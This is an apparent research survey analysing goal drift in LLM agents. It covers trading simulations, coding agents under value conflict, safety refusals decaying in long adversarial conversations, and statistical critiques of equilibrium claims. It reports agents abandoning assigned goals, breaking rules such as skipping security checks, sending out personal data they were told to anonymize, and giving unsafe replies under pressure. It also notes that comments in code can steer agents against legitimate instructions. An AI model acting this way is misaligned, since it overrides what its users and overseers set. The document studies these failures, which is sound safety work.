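A longer first phase means a longer context, more examples of profit-seeking and a larger portfolio of the wrong stocks. To find out which of these matters, Arike and colleagues replaced parts of what the agent carried into the second phase:

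| What the agent started the second phase with | Drift |
|---|---|
| Its own record of pursuing profit | Rises with the length of the first phase |
| One repeated token, filling the same length | Much lower, with one exception |
| The original user messages, with random strings as its replies | Rises with the number of such replies |
| An empty context, with the portfolio unchanged | No clear rise with the length of the first phase |

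The second row suggests that length alone isn't enough to cause drift, though Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell was the exception. The last row suggests the same for the portfolio. The remaining explanation is the record of the agent's earlier behavior, which fits the idea that agents imitate what they have been doing. Imitation would also explain why pressure alone had so little effect with the strong prompt, since an agent that copies its earlier replies in that setting stays on its goal. After a goal switch, copying its earlier behavior takes it away from its current goal.

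The random strings were meant to test imitation directly, but the way drift is scored weakens the test. An agent that copied them would make no tool calls, and failing to act counts as maximum drift. A high score could therefore reflect a breakdown in an agent that has no competing goal. For each model, Arike and colleagues compared drift in this test with drift in the original experiment at only five phase lengths. They found that most of the correlations weren't significant, and they consider the evidence for imitation only suggestive. The evidence against token distance as an explanation is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

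They also swapped transcripts between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued a first phase written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but they suggested an experiment that later researchers carried out with newer models.

### Inherited drift and the initial state

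The researchers behind *Inherited Goal Drift* put newer models into the same simulation, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They replaced the cumulative score with one for each step:

D(t) = 0.5 − 0.5·(S(t) − M(t)) / T(t)

Here S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 when the agent follows its goal completely and 1 when it does the opposite. Unlike the cumulative score, it can return to 0 if the agent goes back to following its goal.

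When they started fresh with the profit goal, all the newer models stayed at zero drift through 30 steps of pressure, apart from small fluctuations. Each model then took over one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continued it for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

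The two experiments measure different parts of a system's response. If an input u starts at turn 0 and stays constant, the first-order example gives

y(t) = aᵗ·y(0) + b·u·(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

The first term is what remains of the initial state, and the second is the effect of the input. A fresh agent starts at y(0) = 0, so the 30-step experiment measures only the second term. Since the newer agents stayed at zero, b must be close to zero for this kind of pressure. But that experiment provides almost no information about a, because there was no drift to decay. The takeover starts the agent at a large y(0), so it shows whether the drift decays. With a = 0.8, 11% of the initial drift would remain after ten steps.

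An agent can therefore pass any number of pressure tests from a fresh start and still fail to recover from a bad state. No single first-order model fits Qwen3-235B in both experiments. If pressure has no effect, its drift can rise after the takeover only if the coefficient *a* is above 1, but then the small fluctuations in the fresh runs should have grown too. This dependence on the starting point could be a sign of hysteresis.

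Besides the text, the new agent inherits the stocks that GPT-4o mini bought, and the score counts them. Suppose the portfolio holds 30 equal quarterly budgets in the wrong stocks, and the new agent invests the next ten correctly but sells nothing. Ignoring price changes, its score would fall only from 1 to 0.75. Some models behaved much like this in the goal-switching version. When the researchers removed a sentence saying that existing holdings should also serve the goal, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully, so part of what looks like inherited drift can come from an unclear instruction.

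It would help to repeat the experiment with the portfolio reset and the transcript kept, and with a GPT-4o mini transcript that hadn't drifted. All the takeovers under direct pressure also began from the same transcript, so the results cover recovery from only one initial state.

In another of their experiments, which did not use the weaker agent, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited the system prompt to require low emissions instead. The prompt then conflicted with the agent's own record, similar to one of the four combinations of prompt and transcript proposed in the previous section. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did too. Almost no runs ended between the two goals, so an average over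 runs would wrongly suggest that agents tended to compromise.

Whether a model inherits drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and leaves fewer earlier decisions to undo.

### Pressure without a drifted start

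Newer agents don't always resist direct pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favored one value over another. One rule required the agent to skip a security check to save time. The researchers ran the tasks both with and without comments in the code that argued against the rule. They also reversed each rule to see whether agents drifted equally in both directions. Runs with and without comments had the same number of tasks, so comparing them separates the effect of pressure from that of length fairly well.

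GPT-5 mini never broke the rule about skipping the security check at the start, but was breaking it in all ten runs by step 9. Once comments were present, it also went from never breaking a rule against anonymizing user data to almost always breaking it. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke one rule more often over time even without pressure. A judge looking for deliberate violations didn't confirm these, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents broke the rule by mistake.

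Most of this drift was toward more security or privacy than the rule allowed, which makes it look less worrying than it is. Anyone who can write comments in the code could invent a security concern to make the agent ignore legitimate instructions. And Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, sending out personal data that it was instructed to anonymize.

The rising curves still don't establish that the agents respond slowly. The comments ranged from a colleague's tip to a notice about legal penalties, and the agent's context held more of them at each step. An agent that responded immediately to everything in its context, with no memory of its own behavior, would also violate the rule more often as the comments accumulated. An experimenter could distinguish slow from immediate responses by keeping the number and severity of visible comments constant from the first step.

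### Refusals in long adversarial conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) contains the longest record of refusals under pressure. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard, a classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

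They measured depth by counting messages from both sides, so depths 1, 11 and 101 are the model's 1st, 6th and 51st replies. Up to depth 11, they generated two versions of every message and followed all the branches, which produced 2,048 conversations from each of ten random seeds. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies.

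| Model and request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All six rates fell steeply at first and then more slowly, on average by about 9 percentage points per reply up to the 6th reply and about 0.4 points per reply after that. The first-turn rates are rough because each is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten seeds, so the difference between 85% and 100% is just three replies.

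The differences between models are harder to interpret. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest rate for both requests by the end, but the user it faced was also played by Gemma-4-26B. Its low rate could mean that it gives in more easily or that it is more persuasive when playing the user. Testing every model against the same user would separate these explanations, though Salmani and Lewis didn't set out to rank the models.

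The simulated user kept the same goal throughout but adapted its messages to each reply. The model's replies continued to get worse even as the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, so the user didn't seem to be simply becoming more aggressive. This suggests that the earlier exchanges matter, perhaps because the model's own unsafe replies serve as examples for later ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a message such as "go on" looks harmless by itself but can still ask for more harmful detail.

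There was no matching conversation with a harmless user, so Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone. Models respond very differently from one another to padding, so length could have added to the decline or partly hidden it. An experimenter could estimate the effect of length by making the harmful request for the first time after 50 turns of ordinary conversation. A safe reply also isn't necessarily a refusal, since a model can respond safely by changing the subject.

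### Which curves level off

| Experiment | Input | Length | Course of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in coding sessions, Ding and colleagues | Ordinary work | 9,643 steps | Shifts early, then stays flat |
| Persona in goal-oriented dialogue, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fixed list of requests | 102 turns | Declines from turn 7, still above the default |
| Newer trading agents, *Inherited Goal Drift* | Random pressure | 30 steps | Stays at zero |
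| The same agents after a takeover | Random pressure, drifted start | 10 steps | Recovers, persists or worsens, depending on the model |
| GPT-5 mini skipping security checks, Saebo and colleagues | Accumulating comments | 12 steps | Rises to 100% by step 9 |
| Safe replies, Salmani and Lewis | Adaptive user | 51 replies | Falls quickly, then slowly |

The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues recorded show the clearest plateau. GPT-5 mini's curve also stops rising, but only because a violation rate can't exceed 100%. The underlying tendency could have kept growing, and an experimenter could detect this only by removing the comments and measuring how long the agent took to recover.

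The takeover runs are too short to show where most of the agents would end up. A model with half its initial drift left after ten steps could be recovering slowly or have settled there. In very short records, the effect of a particular question can also look like a trend. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 medical conversations of three turns each, in which the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% and then fell to 53.1%. Among conversations that began safely, the unsafe rate at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of question, so a change of question could produce this overshoot-like pattern without any dynamics.

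The adversarial conversations are long enough, but three points per curve are too few to determine its shape. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, an exponential with a half-life of about three replies and a floor at 28% passes through all three points, and so does a curve that, after the 6th reply, falls with the logarithm of the number of replies. The exponential predicts 29% safe replies at reply 20 and 28% at reply 200, while the logarithmic curve predicts 36% and 17%. Salmani and Lewis measured every reply between the three points and describe a further decline near the end of the conversations, which counts against the early floor. Fitting both curves to the full record would be a better test and wouldn't require new conversations.

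## Does drift settle at a stable level?

A drifting agent may settle near a new level, or it may keep drifting for as long as it runs. A stable linear model can describe the first case, but the second requires a model with a pole at or above 1.

*Drift No More?*, by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, makes the main case that drift settles. It concludes that drift fluctuates around an equilibrium level, where the average change between turns is zero, and that reminders of the goal lower this level, but its published numbers support a weaker conclusion.

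### Measuring drift against GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a test model and GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behavior that fits the goal. At turn t,

D(t) = KL(q(t) ‖ p(t)),

where q(t) is the test model's set of probabilities for the next tokens and p(t) is GPT-4.1's, given the original goal and the conversation so far. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

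In the first of two tasks, a model rewrote a short passage over eight turns. The model had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. The user made requests that increasingly conflicted with these rules, asking for a more conversational style at turn 2 and a personal anecdote at turn 3. In the second task, taken from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the test models played the customer, so the results describe drift in simulated users, not in the agents serving them. One simulated customer gave out a date of birth despite an instruction to withhold it.

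In both tasks, the divergence went up and down without growing steadily. But D includes permanent differences between the models as well as drift. In the fits below, the level was about 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1 measured against itself. Much of that gap probably exists from the first turn, because Llama writes differently from GPT-4.1.

The measure can also miss drift that both models share. GPT-4.1 receives the same conflicting requests, so if both models drop the formal tone in similar ways, D stays low even though both have broken the rule.

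### What a negative slope means

To test for an equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues used the regression introduced earlier:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise.

They took −a/b as the equilibrium and interpreted the negative slope b as a restoring force that pulls the agent back when it drifts too far.

However, b would be negative even if nothing pulled the agent back. Suppose D(t) is a fixed mean plus fresh, independent noise with variance s² at every turn. An unusually high value is then usually followed by a lower one, because the noise that made it high doesn't repeat. This is regression to the mean. The covariance between D(t) and the next change is −s², and the variance of the change is 2s², since it contains two separate noise terms. It follows that

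b = −s² / s² = −1

R² = (−s²)² / (s² · 2s²) = 0.5

correlation = −√0.5 ≈ −0.71.

The table compares these values with the fits. Dongre and colleagues published b and the R² for the change. The other two columns follow from those numbers by algebra and don't appear in their paper.

| Model and condition | b | Turn-to-turn coefficient, 1 + b | R² for the change | R² for the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
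| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.494 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.626 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, no reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.494 | 0.002 |
| Llama 70B, reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 0.278 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 8B, no reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 0.723 | 0.19 |
| Llama 8B, reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 0.538 | 0.29 |
| Independent noise | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without reminders, the divergence of GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B behaves almost exactly like independent noise. The fits explain about half of the variance in the change in divergence from one turn to the next, but only 0.2% of the variance in the next turn's divergence, so the divergence at one turn is practically useless for predicting the divergence at the next.

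GPT-4.1 works as a control here, because the reference is the same model. There should be little drift to correct, yet its slope is about as steep as Llama 70B's. (Dongre and colleagues also put GPT-4.1's divergence from itself below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with a fitted level of 1.8.)

The fit for Llama 8B with reminders describes an unstable system. With a coefficient of −1.44, any deviation changes sign and grows by 44% each turn, reaching about 13 times its original size after seven turns. The real series didn't do this. More likely, one unusual value distorted the fit. For the published b and R² to be consistent, the values at turns 2 to 8 must have had about 2.7 times the standard deviation of those at turns 1 to 7. Turn 8 is the only turn in the first group that isn't in the second, and Dongre and colleagues report that every model's behavior shifted at that turn.

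#### The same problem in medicine

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes this problem in medical trials where blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients with the highest initial readings, a pattern that disappeared under a more suitable analysis. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection to the rule that most stroke patients recover a fixed proportion of lost function. They showed that two unrelated sets of scores with equal variance give a correlation of −0.71 between the first score and the change. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that the correlation for such scores should therefore be tested against −0.71, not zero.

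Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, defend the rule by arguing that regressing the change on the first score is the same model as regressing the second score on the first, with identical errors, so writing it in terms of change doesn't make the relationship false. Their algebra is correct and applies to drift too. But a negative slope alone is not evidence of a restoring force, because a series with no memory has a slope of −1.

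#### What the fit can't rule out

Independent noise around a fixed mean also stays near one level, so the data are compatible with an equilibrium, but also with slow growth hidden by the noise.

Suppose the divergence rises by 0.1 every turn, without limit, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over eight turns, the growth is small compared with the noise, and the expected slope is about −0.96, the same as the value for GPT-4.1. The formula −a/b then gives a number close to the average of the recorded values, even though no equilibrium exists.

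For the same reason, these fits can't be used to estimate a decay rate. A coefficient of 0.04 would ordinarily mean that 96% of a displacement disappears within one turn, but here it more likely means that most of the variation was noise.

### Why eight turns are too few

Each fit appears to use only seven points, the changes between eight turns. The paper doesn't need to state this, because the rank correlations between level and change give it away. All six are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven untied points. (The text describes these correlations as below −0.7, but two of the six are −0.32 and −0.54.)

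With seven points and no reminders, the ordinary regression formula gives a 95% interval for b of roughly −2.1 to 0.2 for GPT-4.1 and −2.3 to 0.2 for Llama 70B. Dongre and colleagues instead resampled whole conversations and got intervals entirely below zero. Resampling can reduce the uncertainty from random variation between conversations, but it doesn't remove the bias from fitting short series.

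This bias can be large. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give an approximate formula for it. If the true turn-to-turn coefficient is φ and the series has n values, the usual estimate is off by about

−(1 + 3φ) / n.

An agent with φ = 0.9 loses only 10% of a displacement per turn. Over eight turns the bias is −0.46, so the estimate of φ averages 0.44, and b appears as −0.56 instead of −0.1. Even as the restoring force approaches zero, the formula gives a slope of about −0.5. These figures are rough because the approximation is meant for longer series, but they show that the bias alone wouldn't usually produce the slopes near −1 in the table. The bias and measurement noise together could.

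Averaging thousands of separate eight-turn fits wouldn't help, since each has the same bias. Sørbye and colleagues offer a better correction based on simulations, but it only covers series of at least ten values and makes the estimates more variable. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, found that every method they tested performed poorly with ten values, and they cite a standard recommendation of at least 50.

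### What reminders change

The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence that drift settles at an equilibrium. On τ-bench, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the goal, the customer's profile and the conversation.

| Model | Divergence, without → with reminders | Judge's score, without → with reminders |
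|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect afterwards may be larger. The comparison runs received no extra message, so the effect could come from restating the goal or from the interruption itself. Stability alone isn't reassuring, because without reminders the models stayed between "poorly aligned" and "partially aligned" on the judge's scale.

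Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift in the equilibrium, but their table shows a fall for GPT-4.1 (1.8 to 0.6) and Llama 8B (20.4 to 17.6) and a rise for Llama 70B (14.8 to 15.7). Each fit also pools the turns before and after the reminders, so none of these numbers measures the level where a reminded agent would settle.

Reminders can lower the average score without lowering the equilibrium. In the earlier example with a = 0.8, a constant disturbance of 1 takes the score to 5. If a reminder immediately lowers the score by 2 but has no lasting effect, the score climbs back toward 5. Repeating the reminder every five turns would bring the long-run average down to 3, but the score would return to 5 once the reminders stopped. A reminder that keeps working for as long as it stays in the context acts like a held input and does lower the equilibrium.

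There is some evidence for both patterns. Dongre and colleagues saw drift resume after some reminders, while the persona reminder that Ding and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 kept its effect through more than 50 later messages. To tell which pattern applies, an experimenter has to give one reminder and then measure drift over many turns without giving another.

#### An error in the theoretical bound

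*Drift No More?* also gives a theoretical argument for settling. If each turn shrinks the distance from the equilibrium D* by a factor λ below 1, random disturbances are at most ε, and reminders have an average strength δ, the claimed bound is

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ).

When reminders are stronger than the noise, as the paper recommends, the last term of the bound is negative. The first term shrinks toward zero, so the bound eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for a distance. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ = 2 and a starting distance of 8, the bound is negative from turn 3 onward.

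The error comes from measuring the distance to the old equilibrium. A constant push of δ per turn moves the equilibrium to D* − δ/(1 − λ). In a linear model, the distance to this new level is at most ε/(1 − λ) plus λᵗ times its starting value. This bound is never negative. It still assumes the shrinking that the argument was supposed to explain, so it isn't evidence that agents settle.

#### When the model already knows the rule

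Reminders may do little to reduce drift if forgetting isn't the cause. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research proposals from written briefs with firm limits, such as limits on budget. Over six turns, the user kept asking for more novelty, a stronger design or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation. The models restated it almost perfectly, even when their proposals no longer complied with it.

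In another condition, the models also had to restate the brief in the conversation itself after turns 2 and 4. The table gives the share of runs whose final proposal stretched or broke at least one limit that the model could restate.

| Model | Pressure only | Pressure with restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
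| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The restatements clearly helped Qwen. They probably helped Sonnet more than the table suggests, because an output limit cut off many of its answers. Among Sonnet's complete final answers, the failure rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20. The rate changed little or not at all for the other three models. In most failures, the model stretched a limit rather than violating it outright.

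The effect of a reminder may also depend on the type of message that carries it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose software adds short reminders during long sessions, such as a reminder to run the tests after editing code. In early experiments, the model complied noticeably more often when the reminder was a user message than when it was a system message. The paper gives no figures, but this result suggests that an experiment on reminders should keep the message type fixed.

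#### Can drift reverse?

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that corrections can slow drift but never reverse it unless someone clears the context, because the uncorrected text otherwise stays there and keeps influencing later replies. This conflicts with the idea of a restoring force.

An agent can return to its goal while the text it produced or read during drift is still in its context. In one of the rewriting runs, where the limit was 130 words, Llama 8B wrote 170 and then 160 words. After a reminder it wrote 125, although both overlong answers were still in the context. In the trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5.1 returned to its goal while it could still read another agent's drifted record. The old text could still make a relapse more likely. An experimenter could test this by copying the run after the correction,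 deleting the old text from one copy, and comparing how often each copy relapses.

### One output can settle while another keeps growing

Kruthof also scored each turn for two of the models, which gives a direct test of settling. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence to the brief fell sharply at turn 2 and then stayed roughly flat. That one step accounted for 88% of its total decline from turn 1 to turn 5. GPT-5.4's adherence didn't change.

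However, the proposals kept getting more complicated. Averaged over both models, excess complexity rose by 1.13 points on a scale from 0 to 4 at turn 2, and by another 0.51 by turn 5. An experimenter who recorded only adherence would conclude that Flash-Lite had settled by turn 2 and miss its continuing drift in complexity.

Each of these curves needs its own control. When the user wrote only "Continue", neither model's adherence dropped at turn 2, so the drop under pressure came from the pressure itself. But complexity still rose gradually, so part of the later growth under pressure may come from the number of turns.

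The level at which a score settles also depends on which model grades it. GPT-5.4 rated adherence 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did for the same proposals, although the declines were similar in size under both judges. Two studies with different judges could therefore report different equilibria for the same agent.

Five turns are too few to show that adherence would stay flat for fifty. In the adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis recorded, the rate of safe replies also began to fall more slowly early on, but it was still falling dozens of replies later.

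### Accelerating drift in a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports drift that speeds up. Its stability index, on which 1 is perfect stability, combines 12 measures, including the consistency of answers, tool use and agreement between agents. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400.

These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not recordings of working agents. Rath modeled systems on the assumed behavior of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so the acceleration reflects the rules of the simulation. So do the fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and the 81.5% reduction in drift when three countermeasures are combined.

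Both the data and the months are simulated, which is easy to miss because the paper refers to what "our data shows" and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The two stretches above add up to a fall of 0.54 in 200 interactions, but Rath reports that the fastest-falling group of measures declined by 46% over 500 interactions, which is at most 0.46 on an index that starts no higher than 1. The two figures can't both describe the same average curve unless the index recovered in between.

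Rath proposes that an agent's odd outputs become examples for its later ones. This mechanism is plausible and fits some of the evidence on imitation, but the simulation assumes the strength of the feedback, which can only be estimated by measuring real agents. Persona drift did not accelerate in this way in the long coding sessions in *ContextEcho*, where the gap stayed flat over thousands of steps.

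### Telling a restoring force from noise or slow growth

Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring changes over more than one turn. The table shows the expected variance of D(t+k) − D(t) for three invented series. The first is independent noise with variance 1. The second has the same variance but keeps 80% of each displacement from one turn to the next, as in the earlier example. The third is a random walk, which adds a new random step each turn and does not tend to return to any particular level.

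| Turns apart, k | Independent noise | Restoring force, a = 0.8 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Drift with a restoring force and drift that follows a random walk look the same when scores are compared one turn apart. At 20 turns apart, the typical difference between scores has leveled off under a restoring force but has kept growing under a random walk. If drift grows steadily in one direction, the average score over many runs should rise with the turn number. An eight-turn record is too short for either comparison.

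Measurement noise adds the same amount to every row, so it can hide these differences but doesn't change their pattern. An experimenter can estimate the noise by copying the agent at one turn and scoring several independent replies. To avoid regression to the mean, the experimenter can use one of these scores to pick out the runs that seem to have drifted most and another as their starting value, so that chance error in the first score isn't mistaken for recovery.

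Deliberately displacing the agent would be more informative than waiting for it to drift. The experimenter could start some copies well above the suspected equilibrium and others well below it, then run them all under the same conditions. With a restoring force, both groups would approach the same level. With slow growth and no restoring force, both would rise while the gap between them stayed the same. If the groups settled at different levels, the agent might have several stable states. Regression to the mean can't create the convergence, because the experimenter chooses the starting points instead of selecting runs for their extreme scores.

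Researchers who have only ordinary recordings can borrow methods from ecology, where a similar question is whether a population shrinks after growing too large. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* simulated populations without such regulation, measured the negative slope that appeared anyway, and compared the real slope with it. *Population dynamics of the sea snake Emydocephalus annulatus (Elapidae, Hydrophiinae)* fitted one model with a restoring force and one without, then used 1,000 simulated datasets to judge whether the difference in fit could be due to chance. Both methods would also work for drift scores, provided the simulated records have the same length and noise as the real ones.

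A good fit doesn't prove that a restoring force exists. *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation* notes that most ecological studies of regulation relied on how well a model fitted existing data, not on how well it predicted new data. For an agent, the corresponding test is to fit a model of slow growth and a model of settling to the first 50 turns, then see which better predicts the next 50. The two models' forecasts should be quite different.

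## Can periodic inputs reveal lag or oscillation?

Random variation in an agent's replies can easily hide its response to one brief disturbance. A periodic input repeats the disturbance on a known schedule, so the experimenter can look for output that follows the same schedule and ignore most of the rest. If the agent has memory, its behavior will lag behind the input. If it tends to oscillate, it will respond more strongly to inputs near the frequency at which it oscillates.

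### Fitting a sine and a cosine

Suppose the pressure on an agent rises and falls as u(t) = sin(ωt), where ω is 360° divided by the period in turns. The experimenter fits the recorded scores by ordinary regression with

y(t) = p·sin(ωt) + q·cos(ωt) + m.

Here m is the average level, and the fitted wave has amplitude √(p² + q²). The gain is this amplitude divided by the input's amplitude. A wave that follows the input without delay needs only the sine term, but a delayed wave usually needs the cosine term too, so the relative values of p and q give the phase.

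For the first-order example with a = 0.8 and a period of eight turns, p is −0.18 and q is −1.39, which gives the gain of 1.40 and the delay of 2.2 turns shown earlier.

If each turn adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, 64 recorded turns are enough to estimate this gain with a standard error of about 0.12. The pulse experiment needed a hundred pairs of runs to get the same standard error. However, a single sine measures the response at only one frequency. The experimenter also has to discard about the first ten turns, while the effect of the starting state fades, and add a linear term to the regression if the agent drifts steadily during the run.

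### What the second harmonic reveals

Unlike an LTI system, a nonlinear system usually responds to a sine wave with added harmonics, which are waves at multiples of the input frequency. Suppose the input u is A·sin(ωt) and the response is u + 0.3·u². Because sin²x = (1 − cos 2x)/2, the squared term adds a constant shift of 0.15·A² and a wave of amplitude 0.15·A² at twice the input frequency. The amplitude of this second harmonic is 0.15·A times that of the wave at the input frequency, so doubling the input amplitude doubles the relative distortion.

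A ceiling on an agent's score could distort its response to a periodic input, because a reminder can't raise the score of an agent that is already fully in character. If the score falls during the pressure half of each cycle and stays flat during the reminder half, the second harmonic can be 42% as large as the first.

If a score flattens equally at the top and bottom of its scale, this nonlinearity produces a third harmonic but no second, so it makes sense to fit both. *Frequency Response of Nonlinear Systems* adds a measure of distortion to gain and phase, and plots all three against the input's amplitude as well as its frequency. Amplitude matters for an agent because a gain measured under mild pressure may not hold under strong pressure.

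### Why cycles shorter than two turns are invisible

An input that changes once per turn can't alternate between on and off with a period shorter than two turns. Scores taken once per turn can't reliably identify shorter cycles either, because a behavior that repeats every 1.5 turns can give exactly the same scores as one that repeats every three. A coding agent that takes several steps per turn could alternate between careful and hasty work within a turn, and only probes between steps would detect it.

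When the input has a period of exactly two turns, the sine term is zero at every whole turn, so the fit can use only the cosine term. The experimenter can see whether the score flips with the input, but can't tell a delay of one turn from a delay of three.

The less often an agent is probed, the longer a cycle must be to be detected. With probes about a hundred turns apart, as in *ContextEcho*, only cycles longer than about 200 turns are visible.

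### A benchmark without memory

*MathBode* applies this method to mathematics. It varies one number in a problem as a sine wave over 64 steps, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles, and fits one sine wave to the model's answers and another to the exact answers. Gain and phase here describe the model's wave relative to the exact one. The paper tests DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Mixtral 8×7B on five families of problems: linear equations, pairs of linear equations, saturating ratios, compound interest and similar triangles.

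*MathBode* reports that most models are low-pass, with a phase lag that typically grows with frequency. This lag probably doesn't reflect a slow response to earlier questions, because each question probably went into a fresh context where the model couldn't see the earlier ones. *MathBode* doesn't say this explicitly, but nothing in its procedure describes a continuing conversation. The dataset also stores each step as a complete question, such as one about $100 invested at 8% for six years, with no reference to earlier steps.

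#### Why a memoryless response has no lag

Suppose each answer depends only on the current input, so that y = f(sin θ), where θ is the position in the cycle. The input takes the same value at θ and 180° − θ, once while rising and once while falling, so the answers at those two points are equal. The cosine has opposite signs there, so the two contributions to q cancel. Over a full cycle, q is therefore zero for any function f.

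If a system is memoryless, the fitted wave can be in step with the input or inverted, but it can't lag behind. This also applies to the exact answers, because they depend only on the current input. The gain of a memoryless system doesn't vary with frequency, because the answers don't depend on how quickly the input reached its current value.

With a start phase of zero, this holds even for a model that makes erratic mistakes. At all five frequencies, the steps fall symmetrically around the peaks, so most questions appear word for word both as the number rises and as it falls. *MathBode* sets the temperature to zero, so the model always chooses its most likely next token. If it gets a question wrong, it should therefore give the same wrong answer both times, and the cosine terms still cancel.

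#### Where the reported lags could come from

The benchmark also uses start phases of 120° and 240°, where the rising and falling steps use slightly different numbers, so erratic mistakes no longer cancel. A single answer that is wrong by ten times the height of the true wave shifts the fitted phase by 17° if it falls where the input crosses its midpoint.

Mistakes of that size are plausible because the true waves are small. The wording of the interest question is "calculate the compound interest", but the expected answer is the total value, about $159. In one of the smaller sweeps, the correct answer moves only about $3 in either direction. If a model reports just the interest, $59, even once, that answer is off by about $100, more than 30 times the wave's amplitude.

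Sampling can also create a false lag. At the highest frequency there are only four steps per cycle, and the third harmonic becomes indistinguishable from the first. Suppose the correct response is x and a memoryless model answers x − 0.3·x³. With a start phase of 120°, the fit shows a false lead of 4.6°, and with 240° it shows an equal lag. With a start phase of zero the phase is correct, but the gain drops from 0.78 at low frequencies to 0.70, so the model looks slightly low-pass. (Hosted models can also answer the same prompt differently on repeated runs, even at temperature zero.)

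The published averages for 4 and 8 cycles fit this explanation better than a slow response:

| Problem and model | Average distance of gain from 1 | Average phase error |
|---|---|---|
| Compound interest, Mixtral 8×7B | 8.42 | 0.04° |
| Compound interest, GPT-4o | 6.82 | 0.24° |
| Pair of equations, DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.19 | 26.38° |
| Pair of equations, Mixtral 8×7B | 0.62 | 42.40° |
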